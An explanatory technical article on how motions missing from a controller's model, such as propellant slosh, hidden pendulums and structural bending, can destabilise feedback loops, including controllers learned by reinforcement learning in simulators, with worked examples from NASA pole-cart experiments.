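# Unmodelled internal dynamics and the stability of learned controllers

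## What are unmodelled internal dynamics, and when is a control loop unstable?

In control engineering, unmodelled internal dynamics are motions of a real machine that are missing from the mathematical model its controller is based on. Examples include liquid sloshing in a rocket's tank, the bending of a long boom, and the slight lag of a valve. Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless, but a controller that holds the modelled machine steady can drive an omitted motion of the real machine into a growing oscillation. Engineers ran into this problem long before machine learning. It matters again because people now train some controllers by trial and error in a simulator, which is also an incomplete model.

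### A pole on a cart

A pole hinged upright on top of a small cart falls if left alone. A motor can keep it up by moving the cart back under it, much as a person balances a broom on a palm. The cart, pole and motor make up the *plant*, the physical system under control. The *controller* is the rule, nowadays usually a program, that turns *measurements* such as the pole's angle into commands to the motor.

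In this arrangement, called *feedback*, commands change the motion, the motion changes the measurements, and the measurements determine the next commands. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each affects the other. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole. Feedback can steady a plant that would fall over by itself, but it can also make a plant shake when it would otherwise stay still.

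The *state* of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with later commands, determines its future motion. The cart and pole have four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. Hanging a small free pendulum from the pole raises the total to six by adding the pendulum's angle and turning speed. Pei and Rothhaar, in *Demonstration of Launch Vehicle Slosh Instability on Pole-Cart Platform*, built such a rig at NASA to imitate sloshing fuel, and fed back only the four numbers for the cart and pole.

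No sensor in such a rig measures the pendulum, but the pendulum is still part of the control loop. As it swings, it pulls on the pole and changes the pole's angle. The controller responds by moving the cart, which in turn moves the pendulum. Whether this makes the pendulum's swing shrink or grow depends on the timing of the cart's movements relative to the swing.

### Modes, and what stability means

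A plant that moves only slightly away from its resting position behaves, to a good approximation, as a sum of separate patterns of motion. Each pattern is a *mode*. An oscillating mode obeys the equation

x″ + 2ζω₀x′ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x is the size of the displacement, each prime stands for a rate of change in time, ω₀ is the mode's natural frequency in radians per second (one full cycle is 2π radians), and ζ is its *damping ratio*. For ζ between 0 and 1 the mode swings back and forth inside an envelope that shrinks as e^(−ζω₀t). At ζ = 0 the swing never dies away, and at ζ = 1 the displacement returns to rest without oscillating.

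At a damping ratio of ζ = 0.5, less than 3 per cent of the swing remains after one cycle. At ζ = 0.02, a plausible value for a free pendulum, each cycle removes only about 12 per cent. At ζ = −0.02, each cycle adds about 13 per cent, so the swing doubles in five or six cycles. Other modes do not oscillate, such as that of an unattended pole, which topples faster and faster.

A closed loop is *stable* when every one of its modes decays. A single growing mode makes it unstable, however small that mode is at the start. And the modes that count belong to the closed loop, which need not resemble those of the plant alone. Åström and Murray's stripped-down pole shows the difference. For small angles θ, in suitable units, it obeys θ″ = θ + u, where u is the acceleration of the pivot. With u = 0 the angle grows like eᵗ. Apply the command u = −k(θ′ + 2θ), with k an adjustable strength, and the equation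 becomes

θ″ + kθ′ + (2k − 1)θ = 0.

For k = 1 this is a stable mode with frequency 1 and damping ratio 0.5. When k is below 0.5, the last term is negative and the pole falls over. This model stays stable however large k gets, but a large enough k would make a real cart unstable, because the motor, the sensor and the computer all take time to act.

### Gain, lag and the half cycle

Suppose a steady oscillation at a single frequency travels once around the loop, through the controller and the plant and back to its starting point. The loop's *gain* at that frequency is the oscillation's amplitude when it returns divided by its amplitude when it started. The *phase lag* is how late it returns, measured in degrees, with 360° to a full cycle.

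Feedback normally opposes a deviation, so when the pole leans left, the command pushes it right. If the push arrives half a cycle late, the pole is already swinging right, and the push reinforces the motion. If the signal returns at its original size, the oscillation sustains itself. Åström and Murray write this condition as L(iω) = −1, where L(iω) is the response of the controller and plant in series at frequency ω, and −1 means a gain of exactly 1 with a lag of half a cycle.

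A loop with a gain above 1 at a frequency where the lag is half a cycle is usually unstable, but not always. Åström and Murray give an example that is stable with a gain of 12 at such a frequency and becomes unstable if one lowers the gain far enough. The engineer Harry Nyquist devised a reliable test, which is to plot L over all frequencies as a curve in the complex plane and count how many times the curve winds round the point −1.

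A lightly damped mode is awkward because it affects both gain and phase. Near its natural frequency, it amplifies by a factor of about 1/(2ζ), which is 25 for ζ = 0.02. Its phase lag also rises by nearly half a cycle across a narrow band around that frequency. If the model omits the mode, the designer sees neither effect.

A mode is *phase-stable* if the controller's action removes energy from it, and *phase-unstable* if the action adds energy to it. With a phase-unstable mode, the loop is stable only if the mode's own friction removes energy at least as fast as the controller adds it. On Pei and Rothhaar's rig, the mode is phase-stable or phase-unstable depending on where the pendulum hangs on the pole.

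### Margins

Since no model is exact, designers want to know how far a loop is from instability. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* is the extra phase lag it can take before becoming unstable. Both are defined with everything else held fixed. Åström and Murray regard gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30° to 60° as reasonable.

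Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). (Here s stands for taking a rate of change, and at frequency ω it is replaced by iω.) The loop's gain can rise by a factor of 3.6 before an oscillation at 3.16 radians per second stops decaying. Its phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, and a pure delay of just under 0.3 seconds would use up this margin.

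Real plants, however, differ from their models in gain and phase together. The same loop reaches the edge of instability when its gain rises by only 23 per cent and its lag by 23° at once. Hence the *disk margin*, which puts the joint tolerance into one number. On the scale that Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use, a disk margin m means that the loop stays stable for every combined change of gain and phase inside a certain disk of complex numbers, whose diameter runs from 1/m to m on the real axis. A value of 1 means no tolerance at all. The loop above scores 1.59. (Seiler and colleagues put the same result on a scale that starts from 0, where it comes to 0.46.)

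Gain and phase margins, taken separately, can make a control loop look much better than it is. One of Åström and Murray's examples has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70°, both excellent, but one of its closed-loop modes has a damping ratio of only 0.014 and so oscillates for a long time.

Most hand-designed controllers were too simple to combine good gain and phase margins with poor tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. An automated search over a rich class of controllers is not limited in this way, and can improve both margins while reducing the joint tolerance.

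Whether a margin is large enough also depends on the loop's *bandwidth*, which is roughly the highest frequency at which the controller still has a strong effect on the plant. Seiler and colleagues compare measured responses of many hard disk drives with a simple design model. The model matches the drives up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled frequency axis), but above that it differs from them in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45° may be enough for a loop whose bandwidth stays below that point, but it is not enough for a faster loop, because the controller then acts strongly at frequencies where the model is wrong.

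### Three ways for a model to be wrong

A model may have the right structure but a *wrong parameter*. Åström and Murray test a car's cruise control, designed for a mass of 1,600 kg in fourth gear at 25 metres per second, with masses up to 2,000 kg, in three gears, and at speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second. The closed loop stays well damped throughout. A wrong parameter can still destabilise a loop, as the pole with k below 0.5 shows, by shifting modes the designer already knew about.

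An *outside disturbance*, such as a gust of wind or sensor noise, acts on the loop but is not affected by the controller's commands. In a linear loop, a disturbance does not change any mode's frequency or damping, and if the loop is stable, a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. Venkataraman and Seiler emphasize the distinction between noise, which enters from outside, and model error, which is inside the feedback path.

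A *missing state* is different in kind, because it adds modes to the closed loop. The hidden pendulum does this, and so does something as dull as a slow actuator. Åström and Murray compare two plants:

P₁(s) = 100/(s + 1) and P₂(s) = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

P₂ is P₁ with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. Without feedback, their responses to the same sudden input are almost indistinguishable on a plot. Anyone who tested the real plant P₂ this way would accept P₁ as its model.

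Feeding the output directly back with its sign reversed closes the loop. The loop around P₁ has one mode, which decays as e^(−101t). Its gain margin is infinite and its phase margin is about 90°. The loop around P₂ has three modes. One decays quickly, and the other two form an oscillation at about 44 radians per second that grows by about 23 per cent per cycle. The lags in P₂ eliminate the phase margin, because near 45 radians per second, where the loop gain passes through 1, the total lag is about 185°, slightly more than half a cycle. Restoring stability would require cutting the gain from 100 to below about 84, whereas the one-state model has no such limit.

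So the model's excellent margins were useless for judging the plant's stability. A wider search over the model's parameters would not have helped, because P₁ does not produce a growing oscillation for any positive gain and time constant.

Missing states are often harmless. For the cruise control, Åström and Murray calculate that at 5 radians per second the error from omitted, stable dynamics could be about five times as large as the modelled response without threatening stability, provided the error also stays within its limits at other frequencies. The loop can tolerate such a large error because the controller does very little at that frequency. They say the exception is plants with many resonant peaks, which can respond strongly at high frequencies too.

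### A narrower meaning of "internal dynamics"

In nonlinear control theory, "internal dynamics" more specifically means motion that does not show in a chosen output while a controller forces that output to follow its target. When the controller holds the output at exactly zero, the remaining motion is called the *zero dynamics*.

In Åström and Murray's simple steering model, suppose the driver keeps the sideways velocity of a point ahead of the car's rear axle at exactly zero. Any error in the car's heading dies away when the car drives forward but grows when it reverses, even though the output, the sideways velocity, stays at zero.

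That hidden motion is in the model but concealed by the choice of output, whereas unmodelled dynamics are missing from the model, whether or not they show in the measurements. The pendulum on the pole does show, because it changes the pole's angle. Motion can be both hidden and unmodelled, since an unmodelled pendulum may keep swinging while the controller holds the pole upright, but neither property implies the other. The broader sense, motion of the plant that the model lacks, is the relevant one for the loss of stability discussed here.

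### Controllers obtained by learning

In the examples so far, a person wrote down a model and derived a controller from it. A *learned controller* instead gets its parameters from optimisation on data or simulated trials. Its central object is the *policy*, a function that turns observations into commands. The policy may be a neural network with a great many parameters, or it may be as small as one of Venkataraman and Seiler's, which has four. It may also carry memory from one moment to the next, which then becomes part of the closed loop's state and contributes modes too.

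*Reinforcement learning* sets those numbers by trial and error. At each time step t the plant is in a state s_t, the policy issues a command a_t, and a formula that the designer has chosen returns a *reward* r(s_t, a_t), a score for how well things are going. For a balancing task the score might fall as the pole leans further or the motor works harder. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total,

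J = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_N, a_N) ],

where E denotes the average over random noise and N is the last step. One common method estimates in which direction a small change of the parameters would increase J, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Often the policy receives only partial or noisy observations of the state, just as the controller of the pole receives no reading of the pendulum.

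Researchers call many of these methods "model-free" because the algorithm never uses the plant's equations directly. The name can mislead, since training often takes place in a simulator, which Venkataraman and Seiler point out is itself a model. Engineers use simulators because trials on real hardware are slow and break things. They then copy the trained policy onto the physical machine, a step known as *transfer*. After transfer, the policy's parameters stay fixed unless it is also an *adaptive controller*, which keeps adjusting its own parameters while it operates. If the simulator had four state variables and the machine has six, the policy was trained in a loop that lacked the pendulum's mode, which is present on the machine.

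## How does sloshing liquid destabilise a control loop?

Liquid propellant can be up to 90 per cent of a large rocket's weight at liftoff. When the rocket tilts or moves sideways, the surface of the liquid tips, and a wave runs back and forth between the tank walls. The wave and the autopilot affect each other through the rocket's motion, just as the free pendulum and the controller do on the pole-cart rig. Whether the wave dies away or grows depends mostly on where the tank sits and how much friction the liquid meets.

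### A pendulum in place of the liquid

For stability calculations, engineers usually replace the liquid with a simple mechanism that pushes on the tank in the same way. Part of the liquid, mostly deep in the tank, moves with the walls as if it were solid, so they add its mass to that of the rigid vehicle. They model the rest as a pendulum hung inside the tank, or as a mass held between the walls by springs, with a weak damper to represent friction. *Equivalent Mechanical Models for Sloshing* (Capolupo, 2025), a technical note for the European Space Agency, shows that the two mechanisms are interchangeable for small motions.

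Liquid in a tank has many wave patterns, each with its own pendulum, but the first, in which the surface tips from side to side, matters most for flight. For an upright cylinder with a flat bottom, Orr, in *Modeling and Simulation of Rotary Sloshing in Launch Vehicles*, gives its frequency as

ω² = (1.841 a/R) tanh(1.841 h/R),

where R is the tank's radius, h the depth of the liquid and a the acceleration along the tank's axis, as an accelerometer on board would read it. The number 1.841 comes from the shape of the wave in a round tank. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and is nearly 1 once the depth exceeds the radius.

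For a tank of radius 2 m, filled to a depth of 4 m, at 10 m/s² (about one Earth gravity), the formula gives a frequency of 3.03 radians per second, or one full wave every 2.1 seconds. Tripling the acceleration multiplies the frequency by √3, to 5.25 radians per second. Draining the tank has much less effect at first. At a depth of 2 m the frequency is only about 2 per cent lower, and at 1 m it is still 2.59 radians per second. The equivalent pendulum has length a/ω², about 1.09 m for the full tank. This length depends only on the size and shape of the tank and the depth of the liquid, because the acceleration cancels out.

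A larger share of the liquid sloshes as the tank drains. Orr's formula for the moving mass gives 23 per cent at a depth of 4 m, when the tank is full, and 66 per cent at 1 m. If the liquid were water, 11.4 of the 50 tonnes in the full tank would slosh, compared with 8.3 of the 12.6 tonnes left at 1 m. So the rocket can burn three quarters of the tank's contents and lose only about a quarter of its sloshing mass, while the vehicle gets lighter. Winkler, Acquatella and colleagues (2026), in *Lunar Lander Variable-Mass Dynamics Modeling Considering Propellant Sloshing*, find that the moving mass in a spherical tank instead peaks when the tank is between 40 and 80 per cent full. Damping is lowest in the same range, so they advise against fast turns during that part of a descent.

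Smooth walls cause very little friction. For the 2 m tank filled with water, a formula that Orr quotes gives a damping ratio of about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a wave takes about 400 cycles, or nearly 14 minutes, to fall to half its height. Even a weak push from the controller can therefore add energy to the wave faster than friction removes it.

Capolupo puts the useful range of the pendulum model at swings of up to a few tens of degrees. Ottander, Hall and Powers, in *Practical Methodology for the Inclusion of Nonlinear Slosh Damping*, give a rule of thumb that simple models become less valid once the slosh displacement exceeds 10 to 15 per cent of the tank's radius. The pendulum model also needs a steady acceleration to hold the liquid at one end of the tank. For near-weightless flight, no simple model is widely accepted, according to *Low-G Slosh Workshop Results FROM 2023*.

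### How a correction feeds the slosh

Many rockets steer by swivelling an engine at the base, which pushes the base sideways. To turn the nose to the right, the autopilot pushes the base to the left, which shifts the whole rocket to the left and also turns it about its centre of mass. Suppose the sloshing mass is a little ahead of the centre of mass, and the autopilot responds to both the rocket's angle and its turning rate.

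1. The liquid swings to the right and presses on the right-hand wall. Because the tank is ahead of the centre of mass, this accelerates the nose to the right. In a steady oscillation, displacement and acceleration always have opposite signs, so the nose points furthest left when the liquid is furthest right. It therefore turns left while the liquid moves right.
2. The autopilot measures the turn to the left and pushes the base to the left to stop it.
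3. The push shifts the rocket left and swings its nose right. Just ahead of the centre of mass the shift is the larger effect, so the tank accelerates to the left.
4. The liquid is moving right relative to the tank. As the tank accelerates to the left, the liquid runs further up the right-hand wall than it otherwise would.

Half a cycle later the same thing happens with left and right swapped, and the wave again gains energy from the engine. A higher wave turns the rocket more, which produces larger commands.

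The harmful part of the command is proportional to the turning rate, and designers include it to damp the rocket's own oscillation. The part proportional to the angle peaks when the liquid is at the end of its swing. To a first approximation, it adds energy to the wave in one quarter of the cycle and removes it in the next, so it changes only the wave's frequency. The same autopilot command can therefore damp the motion of the rigid rocket very well while exciting the liquid.

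### The danger zone

If the tank is further forward, the third step reverses. Let the rocket have mass M and moment of inertia I, and let the engine push sideways with force f at a distance L behind the centre of mass. A point x ahead of the centre of mass then accelerates sideways by

f (1/M − xL/I).

This is zero at x = I/(LM), the *centre of percussion*, where the shift and the turn cancel. A tank ahead of that point accelerates to the right in the third step and slows the liquid, so the wave loses energy.

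Behind the centre of mass, the first step reverses instead, because the liquid's pressure turns the nose the other way, and the wave again loses energy. The slosh is therefore phase-unstable between the centre of mass and the centre of percussion, and phase-stable on either side. H. F. Bauer published this result in 1963, and rocket engineers call the unstable region the slosh *danger zone*.

For a uniform body of mass M and length 30 m, pushed at its base, the moment of inertia I about the centre of mass is M × 30²/12 = 75M, and the distance L from the base to the centre of mass is 15 m. The centre of percussion is therefore 75/15 = 5 m ahead of the centre of mass, and the danger zone runs from 15 m to 20 m above the base. By this rule, sloshing mass at 17 m gains energy from the controller, while sloshing mass at 10 m or 22 m loses energy.

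The zone moves during flight because draining the tanks shifts the centre of mass. In Pei and Rothhaar's account of NASA's Space Launch System, slosh in the hydrogen tank is phase-stable for all but the first ten seconds of the ascent. Slosh in the oxygen tank starts phase-stable and becomes phase-unstable after the boosters separate.

Bauer's zone leaves out one force. The accelerating rocket pushes the liquid forward, and liquid displaced to one side pushes back off-centre, which also turns the rocket. With this force included, a sloshing mass m displaced by δ turns the nose with an angular acceleration of m(ω²x + a)δ/I, which changes sign at x = −a/ω² instead of at the centre of mass. Ottander and colleagues derived the corrected boundary in 2018. Unless the sloshing mass is a large part of the vehicle, the zone extends behind the centre of mass by almost exactly one pendulum length.

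How far sloshing extends the zone depends on the tank. In a deep cylinder, the extension is a little over half the tank's radius, and it is longer when the liquid is shallow. In the 30 m body, a full tank of radius 2 m would lower the start of the zone from 15 m to about 13.9 m above the base. Ottander and colleagues show a far larger effect in a hypothetical upper stage, where the zone runs from 13.18 m behind the centre of mass to 9.37 m ahead of it. The engine is only 6 m behind the centre of mass, so no position between them is safe. But their numbers imply a sideways slosh of 2 radians per second at more than five Earth gravities, which by the cylinder formula would take a deep tank about 26 m in radius.

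Pei and Rothhaar list four conclusions that Bauer drew for a rigid vehicle with one tank:

- A larger sloshing mass makes the loop less stable.
- A lower slosh frequency moves the danger zone towards the tail, and the slosh then needs more damping.
- A higher slosh frequency reduces the effect of the slosh on the vehicle's stability.
- A lower attitude-control gain also moves the zone towards the tail.

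The last of these means that lowering the gain is not a reliable cure, because it may bring a different tank into the zone. Designers also have limited control over frequency. The tank and the acceleration set the slosh frequency. A filter could in principle keep the controller from acting at that frequency, but Ottander and colleagues point out that the demands of steering and of the rocket's other dynamics often put the controller's bandwidth close to it. The usual remaining option is to add friction inside the tank.

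### The pole-cart experiment

Pei and Rothhaar reproduced this behaviour at NASA's Langley Research Center with the pole and cart from the previous section. The cart weighed 0.56 kg, and the pole weighed 0.28 kg and was 0.64 m long. They represented the slosh with two pendulums, a long one of 0.05 kg and 0.185 m, and a short one of 0.025 kg and 0.115 m. They let each pendulum swing freely from a small angle and fitted a damped oscillation to its motion, which gave damping ratios of 2 per cent for the long pendulum and 3.5 per cent for the short one.

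The controller was a *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. To design one, an engineer writes an objective function that sums squared deviations and squared commands over time, then computes the feedback gains that minimise it for a linear model. Pei and Rothhaar used the LQR to keep the pole upright and the cart near the middle of its track. They kept the gains fixed while varying the pendulum and its attachment point, which was either 0.42 m up the pole or at the pole's pivot on the cart (0 m).

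The pole corresponds only loosely to a rocket, since a rocket turns about its centre of mass and the pole turns about a pivot on the cart, but the two have a similar boundary. Pei and Rothhaar calculate a centre of percussion 0.037 m above the pivot, and in their linear analysis the pendulum's phase becomes unfavourable at roughly 0.04 m. One attachment point is below that height and the other is far above it.

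| Pendulum | Attachment | Linear analysis | What the hardware did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.42 m | Phase-unstable, but stable with 2% damping | Swing grew until it hit the stops at 80° |
| Short | 0.42 m | Phase-unstable, but stable with 3.5% damping | Recovered from a small push, kept oscillating after a larger one |
| Long | 0 m | Phase-stable | Came to rest after a small and a larger push |
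| Short | 0 m | Phase-stable | Came to rest, faster than the long one |

With the long pendulum at 0.42 m, the swing took about 15 seconds to reach the stops. By then the motor command had also reached its limit of 4 volts in each direction. The size of the first push did not affect the outcome.

The short pendulum at the same height settled about 12 seconds after a small push. After a larger push, its swing grew and then levelled off in a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that repeats at a constant size. The command never reached its limit and the pendulum never hit the stops. A linear loop could not behave this way, because if it recovers from a small push, it also recovers from a large one. Testing the rig with only the small push would have made it appear stable.

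Pei and Rothhaar simulated the long pendulum at 0.42 m with the full nonlinear equations, a model of the motor and the measured damping of 2 per cent. The simulated loop was stable, but the real one was not. The simulation included the pendulum with its measured properties, but the loop was so close to instability that small errors determined whether it was stable.

When Pei and Rothhaar lowered the damping in the simulation, it diverged in about 15 seconds, like the hardware. Too high a damping value could therefore explain the mismatch, but an extra lag somewhere in the loop might have had the same effect. Pei and Rothhaar blame unmodelled dynamics and nonlinearities in general, and note that the real damping varied with the pendulum's angle.

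The comparison between the pendulums has a similar weakness, because the long one was heavier, slower and less damped than the short one. The results agree with Bauer's conclusions about mass and frequency, but they cannot separate the effects of mass, frequency and damping. The effect of attachment height is clearer, because the same pendulum with the same controller was unstable at 0.42 m and stable at 0 m.

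### Baffles, and damping that grows with the wave

A ring baffle is a flat ring fixed around the inside of a tank wall. As the liquid moves up and down the wall, it flows around the edge of the ring, and the resulting turbulence takes energy out of the wave. Orr uses 3.7 per cent as a typical damping ratio near a ring baffle, compared with about 0.02 per cent for a large smooth tank. The rings add weight, so designers want as few as possible. SpaceX left them out of the second stage of Falcon 1 and added them after slosh cut short the rocket's second flight.

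Damping from a baffle is not a fixed number. The resistance behaves like drag and grows with the square of the liquid's speed. Suppose that it slows the sloshing mass by b v², where v is the speed and b a constant. Over a cycle of amplitude A, it then removes as much energy as an ordinary linear damper with ratio

ζ = 4bA/(3π).

Doubling the slosh amplitude doubles the damping ratio, so an engineer has to choose an amplitude before running a linear stability calculation, and that choice can determine whether the loop comes out stable. In Ottander and colleagues' upper stage, the loop is unstable at 1 per cent damping. At 3 per cent, the gain and phase margins are both ample, but the loop tolerates too little simultaneous change in gain and phase. It meets their criterion for simultaneous changes at 4.8 per cent, which the tank reaches at a slosh amplitude of 0.48 m.

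Ottander and colleagues therefore ask how large the oscillation will become. A small wave in the danger zone meets little damping and grows. As it grows, the damping rises until it balances the energy coming from the controller, and the wave settles into a limit cycle. To test this, they took the stage with 4.8 per cent damping and degraded the control loop until it was on the edge of instability, by raising the gain by a factor of about 1.7 and adding a delay of 0.17 seconds. They then simulated it with drag-like damping. After about 100 seconds the slosh levelled off at 0.48 m, as predicted, with the engine swivelling by about 0.3° to each side. They had set 0.5° as acceptable. The resting state of this rocket is unstable, but the unforced oscillation that follows may do no harm. (Gusts and manoeuvres can drive it higher, so they recommend simulating those as well.)

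The short pendulum at Langley behaved the opposite way, stable when the swing was small and oscillating when it was large, so we can't assume that a larger motion will always meet enough extra friction to stop it. The assumption also fails for booster tanks without baffles, because their damping is low and hardly changes with wave height, according to *Treatment of Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reductions for Crewed Missions* (Dennehy, VanZwieten and Wall, 2022).

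However, slosh in such tanks can grow very slowly. Dennehy and colleagues, writing for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, note that an unstable wave may not grow noticeably before the unstable part of the flight is over. Friction in the engine's actuators can also hide the problem. While the slosh is small, the commands it causes are too weak to move the engine, so the loop is in effect open. A larger disturbance can overcome the friction and start the instability, even if earlier flights were uneventful.

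### Two tanks, swirling liquid and lunar landers

Most liquid-fuelled rockets carry fuel and oxidiser in separate tanks, but Bauer's rule applies to one tank at a time. Dennehy and colleagues report an analysis by Pei in which each tank lies outside its own danger zone, yet the loop with both tanks is unstable. Both liquids turn the same vehicle, and a single autopilot responds to their combined effect, so sloshing in one tank moves the liquid in the other. Stability can depend strongly on how close the two slosh frequencies are. NASA's *Treatment of Slosh Stability Margin Reductions for Human-Rated Launch Vehicles*, a technical bulletin from August 2022, still gives the one-tank rule as a rule of thumb, but adds that analysing both tanks together can reveal unfavourable phasing that the rule misses.

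Liquid can also move in ways that a pendulum swinging in one plane cannot. In *rotary slosh*, the high point of the wave travels around the wall, as when someone swirls a glass of wine. Linear models leave this out because they treat the two sideways directions as independent. Orr improved an older nonlinear model of Bauer's and gave it separate damping for motion towards the wall, which a ring baffle strongly resists, and motion along the wall, which a baffle barely affects. When Orr simulated a tank shaken just above the liquid's natural frequency, the liquid settled into steady rotation even with 3.7 per cent damping towards the wall. In related runs with slightly stronger shaking, it did so even with damping above 9 per cent.

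Orr then ran many randomised simulations of a whole rocket. In a few of them, slightly unstable slosh with about 1 per cent damping turned into a steady rotation, which a traditional pendulum model did not predict. The energy for the rotation came from a steering manoeuvre about 20 seconds earlier. Orr calls such cases statistically unlikely, but they show that a model with a pendulum added can still miss some slosh motions.

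Lunar landers have small tanks and turn quickly, so terms that some equations for large, slow rockets leave out may matter for them. *New Perspective on Slosh Dynamics in High-Gravity Regimes for Lunar Missions* (Bae, Geohagan and colleagues, 2025) derives the equations again and keeps most of those terms. It also reports that standard references disagree about where to put the pendulum. Some place its mass at the height of the equivalent spring-mounted mass, and others place its hinge there.

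In their tests, only the first choice gave the same force and torque as the spring model. A pendulum pulls on the tank at its hinge, one pendulum length above the mass. A spring-mounted mass pushes sideways lower down, but it also presses backwards off-centre, which supplies the rest of the torque. An engineer who adds a pendulum to equations that already include this off-centre torque may count it twice.

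The same geometry shows that the limits of the danger zone depend on whether one measures to the pendulum's hinge or to the sloshing mass. For the hinge, the zone runs from the centre of mass, as in Bauer's rule, to one pendulum length ahead of the centre of percussion. For the sloshing mass, it runs from one pendulum length behind the centre of mass, as Ottander and colleagues found, to the centre of percussion.

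Bae and colleagues compared both sets of equations with reference models built in separate multibody software. Without damping, both matched their references. With damping, the spring model still matched but the pendulum model did not, and the team had not yet found the cause. Even so, the two kinds of model produced broadly similar slosh in 500 simulated descents and landings. That is reassuring about the overall motion, but damping determines whether a phase-unstable wave grows, and an error in it may explain why the Langley simulation was stable when the hardware was not.

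## How does a flexible structure destabilise a control loop?

Rocket bodies, aircraft wings, robot arms and long satellite booms all bend slightly as they move. Like sloshing liquid, a bending structure can gain energy from a controller. But a flexible body has no single position or angle, so a sensor's reading also depends on where the sensor is mounted. Two masses joined by a spring are enough to show the effect of sensor placement.

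### Two masses and a spring

Two masses, A and B, of 1 unit each, slide along a line. A spring of stiffness k = 50 and a damper of strength c = 0.1 connect them, and a motor pushes A with a force u. The masses can move together without stretching the spring, or they can oscillate against each other while their midpoint stays still. This oscillation is the flexible mode, with a frequency of √(2k) = 10 radians per second and a damping ratio of 1 per cent.

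Suppose the designer overlooks the spring and models the pair as one rigid mass of 2, with measured position y. The control law

u = −2y − 2.83y′

then gives y″ + 1.415y′ + y = 0, a well-damped response at 1 radian per second with a damping ratio of 0.71. In the rigid model the phase margin is about 66°, and the gain can rise without limit.

Now put the sensor on B, so that y = x_B. For motions that vary in time as e^(st), the equation for B and the sum of the equations for both masses are

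(s² + cs + k) x_B = (cs + k) x_A,

s² (x_A + x_B) = −(2 + 2.83s) x_B.

Eliminating x_A leaves a polynomial whose roots are the modes of the closed loop:

s⁴ + 2cs³ + (2k + 2.83c)s² + (2c + 2.83k)s + 2k = 0,

or, in numbers, s⁴ + 0.2s³ + 100.283s² + 141.7s + 100 = 0.

The *Routh test*, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Edward Routh, decides stability from the coefficients alone. For a polynomial s⁴ + a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, every mode decays if all the coefficients are positive and

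a₃a₂a₁ > a₁² + a₃²a₀.

Here the left side is 2,842 and the right side is 20,083, so the loop is unstable. The roots show that the slow motion is almost exactly as designed, at 0.995 radians per second with a damping ratio of 0.71. The flexible mode, at about 10 radians per second, grows as e^(0.607t), doubling every 1.1 seconds. In the linear model, a one-millimetre vibration would reach a metre in under 12 seconds. Repeating the test with larger values of c shows that the structure would need a damping ratio of about 7 per cent for the loop to be stable.

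### The sign of the mode at the sensor

When the masses drift together, measuring B's velocity works as well as measuring A's. In the flexible mode they move in opposite directions, so if A has velocity v, B has velocity −v, and the term −2.83y′ in the control law becomes a force of +2.83v on A. The motor therefore pushes A in the direction it is already moving and supplies energy at a rate of 2.83v². The ends of the damper separate at a speed of 2v, so the damper removes energy at a rate of 0.1 × (2v)² = 0.4v². The motor supplies energy about seven times as fast as the damper removes it, which accounts for the 7 per cent.

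The term −2y does little harm. As with slosh, the part of the command that follows position mainly shifts the mode's frequency.

With the sensor on A, the measured velocity is v, and the same term removes energy at a rate of 2.83v². The polynomial becomes

s⁴ + 3.03s³ + 102.283s² + 141.7s + 100 = 0,

and the two sides of the Routh condition are 43,915 and 20,997, so the loop is stable with the same gains. The controller even damps the vibration its designer left out. At the midpoint of the spring, which doesn't move in the flexible mode, the sensor registers only the drift. Engineers call such a point a *node*.

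| Sensor position | Damping ratio of the slow motion | Damping ratio of the flexible mode | Size of the vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A, where the force acts | 0.70 | 8.1% | Halves in 0.9 s |
| Midpoint of the spring | 0.71 | 1.0% | Halves in 6.9 s |
| On B | 0.71 | −6.0% | Doubles in 1.1 s |

Gevarter (1965), in *Attitude Control of a Flexible, Spinning, Toroidal Manned Space Station*, derived a general formula that covers all three cases. As long as the controller changes a mode only slightly and the other modes are well separated from it, the mode's damping ratio in the closed loop is approximately

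ζ + g·p/(2ω),

where ζ is its natural damping ratio, ω its frequency and g the rate gain per unit of rigid mass, here 1.415. The number p measures how strongly the actuator drives the mode and how strongly the sensor registers it, both relative to the rigid motion. It is +1 with the sensor on A, 0 at the midpoint and −1 on B. Without natural damping, a mode is stable only if p is positive, so that the actuator and the sensor have the same sign in that mode.

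### Where to put the sensor

Putting the sensor next to the actuator, or *collocating* them, is a nearly complete solution when the two are a matching pair. If the actuator applies a force and the sensor measures velocity at the same point and in the same direction, simple rate feedback removes energy from every mode, including unmodelled ones.

A rocket's actuator and sensors are not a matching pair, because its engine pushes sideways while its gyroscopes measure angle and turning rate. How strongly the engine drives a bending mode depends on the sideways movement at the engine, but a gyroscope's reading depends on the slope of the bent body where it sits. Gevarter shows that a force and an angle sensor at the same position can stabilise or destabilise the first bending mode, depending on where that position is. At either end of the vehicle, though, the signs agree for all modes.

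The engine is at the tail, and designers usually mount the gyroscopes much further forward. In the first bending mode, the nose and tail tilt in opposite directions, so forward gyroscopes measure the tilt with the wrong sign. In Gevarter's example, the second mode is stable with the same sensor because its shape has one more bend. A sensor position can therefore suit one mode but not another. For a spinning, wheel-shaped space station, he found no position where a single sensor package would keep the bending modes stable at the gains that attitude control required. He recommended a separate sensor for each control axis, placed beside one of that axis's actuators.

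Moving a sensor across a node reverses the sign of the mode in its reading. In the two-mass example, 1 per cent natural damping allows the sensor to sit beyond the midpoint by only about 7 per cent of the spring's length. Spector and Flashner's *Modeling and Design Implications of Noncollocated Control in Flexible Systems* analyses a beam with a motor at one end, much like a link of a robot arm. The first flexible mode has a node at 74 per cent of the beam's length. Sensors at 70 and 75 per cent therefore lie on opposite sides of the node, and a small error in the model can put the node on the wrong side of a real sensor.

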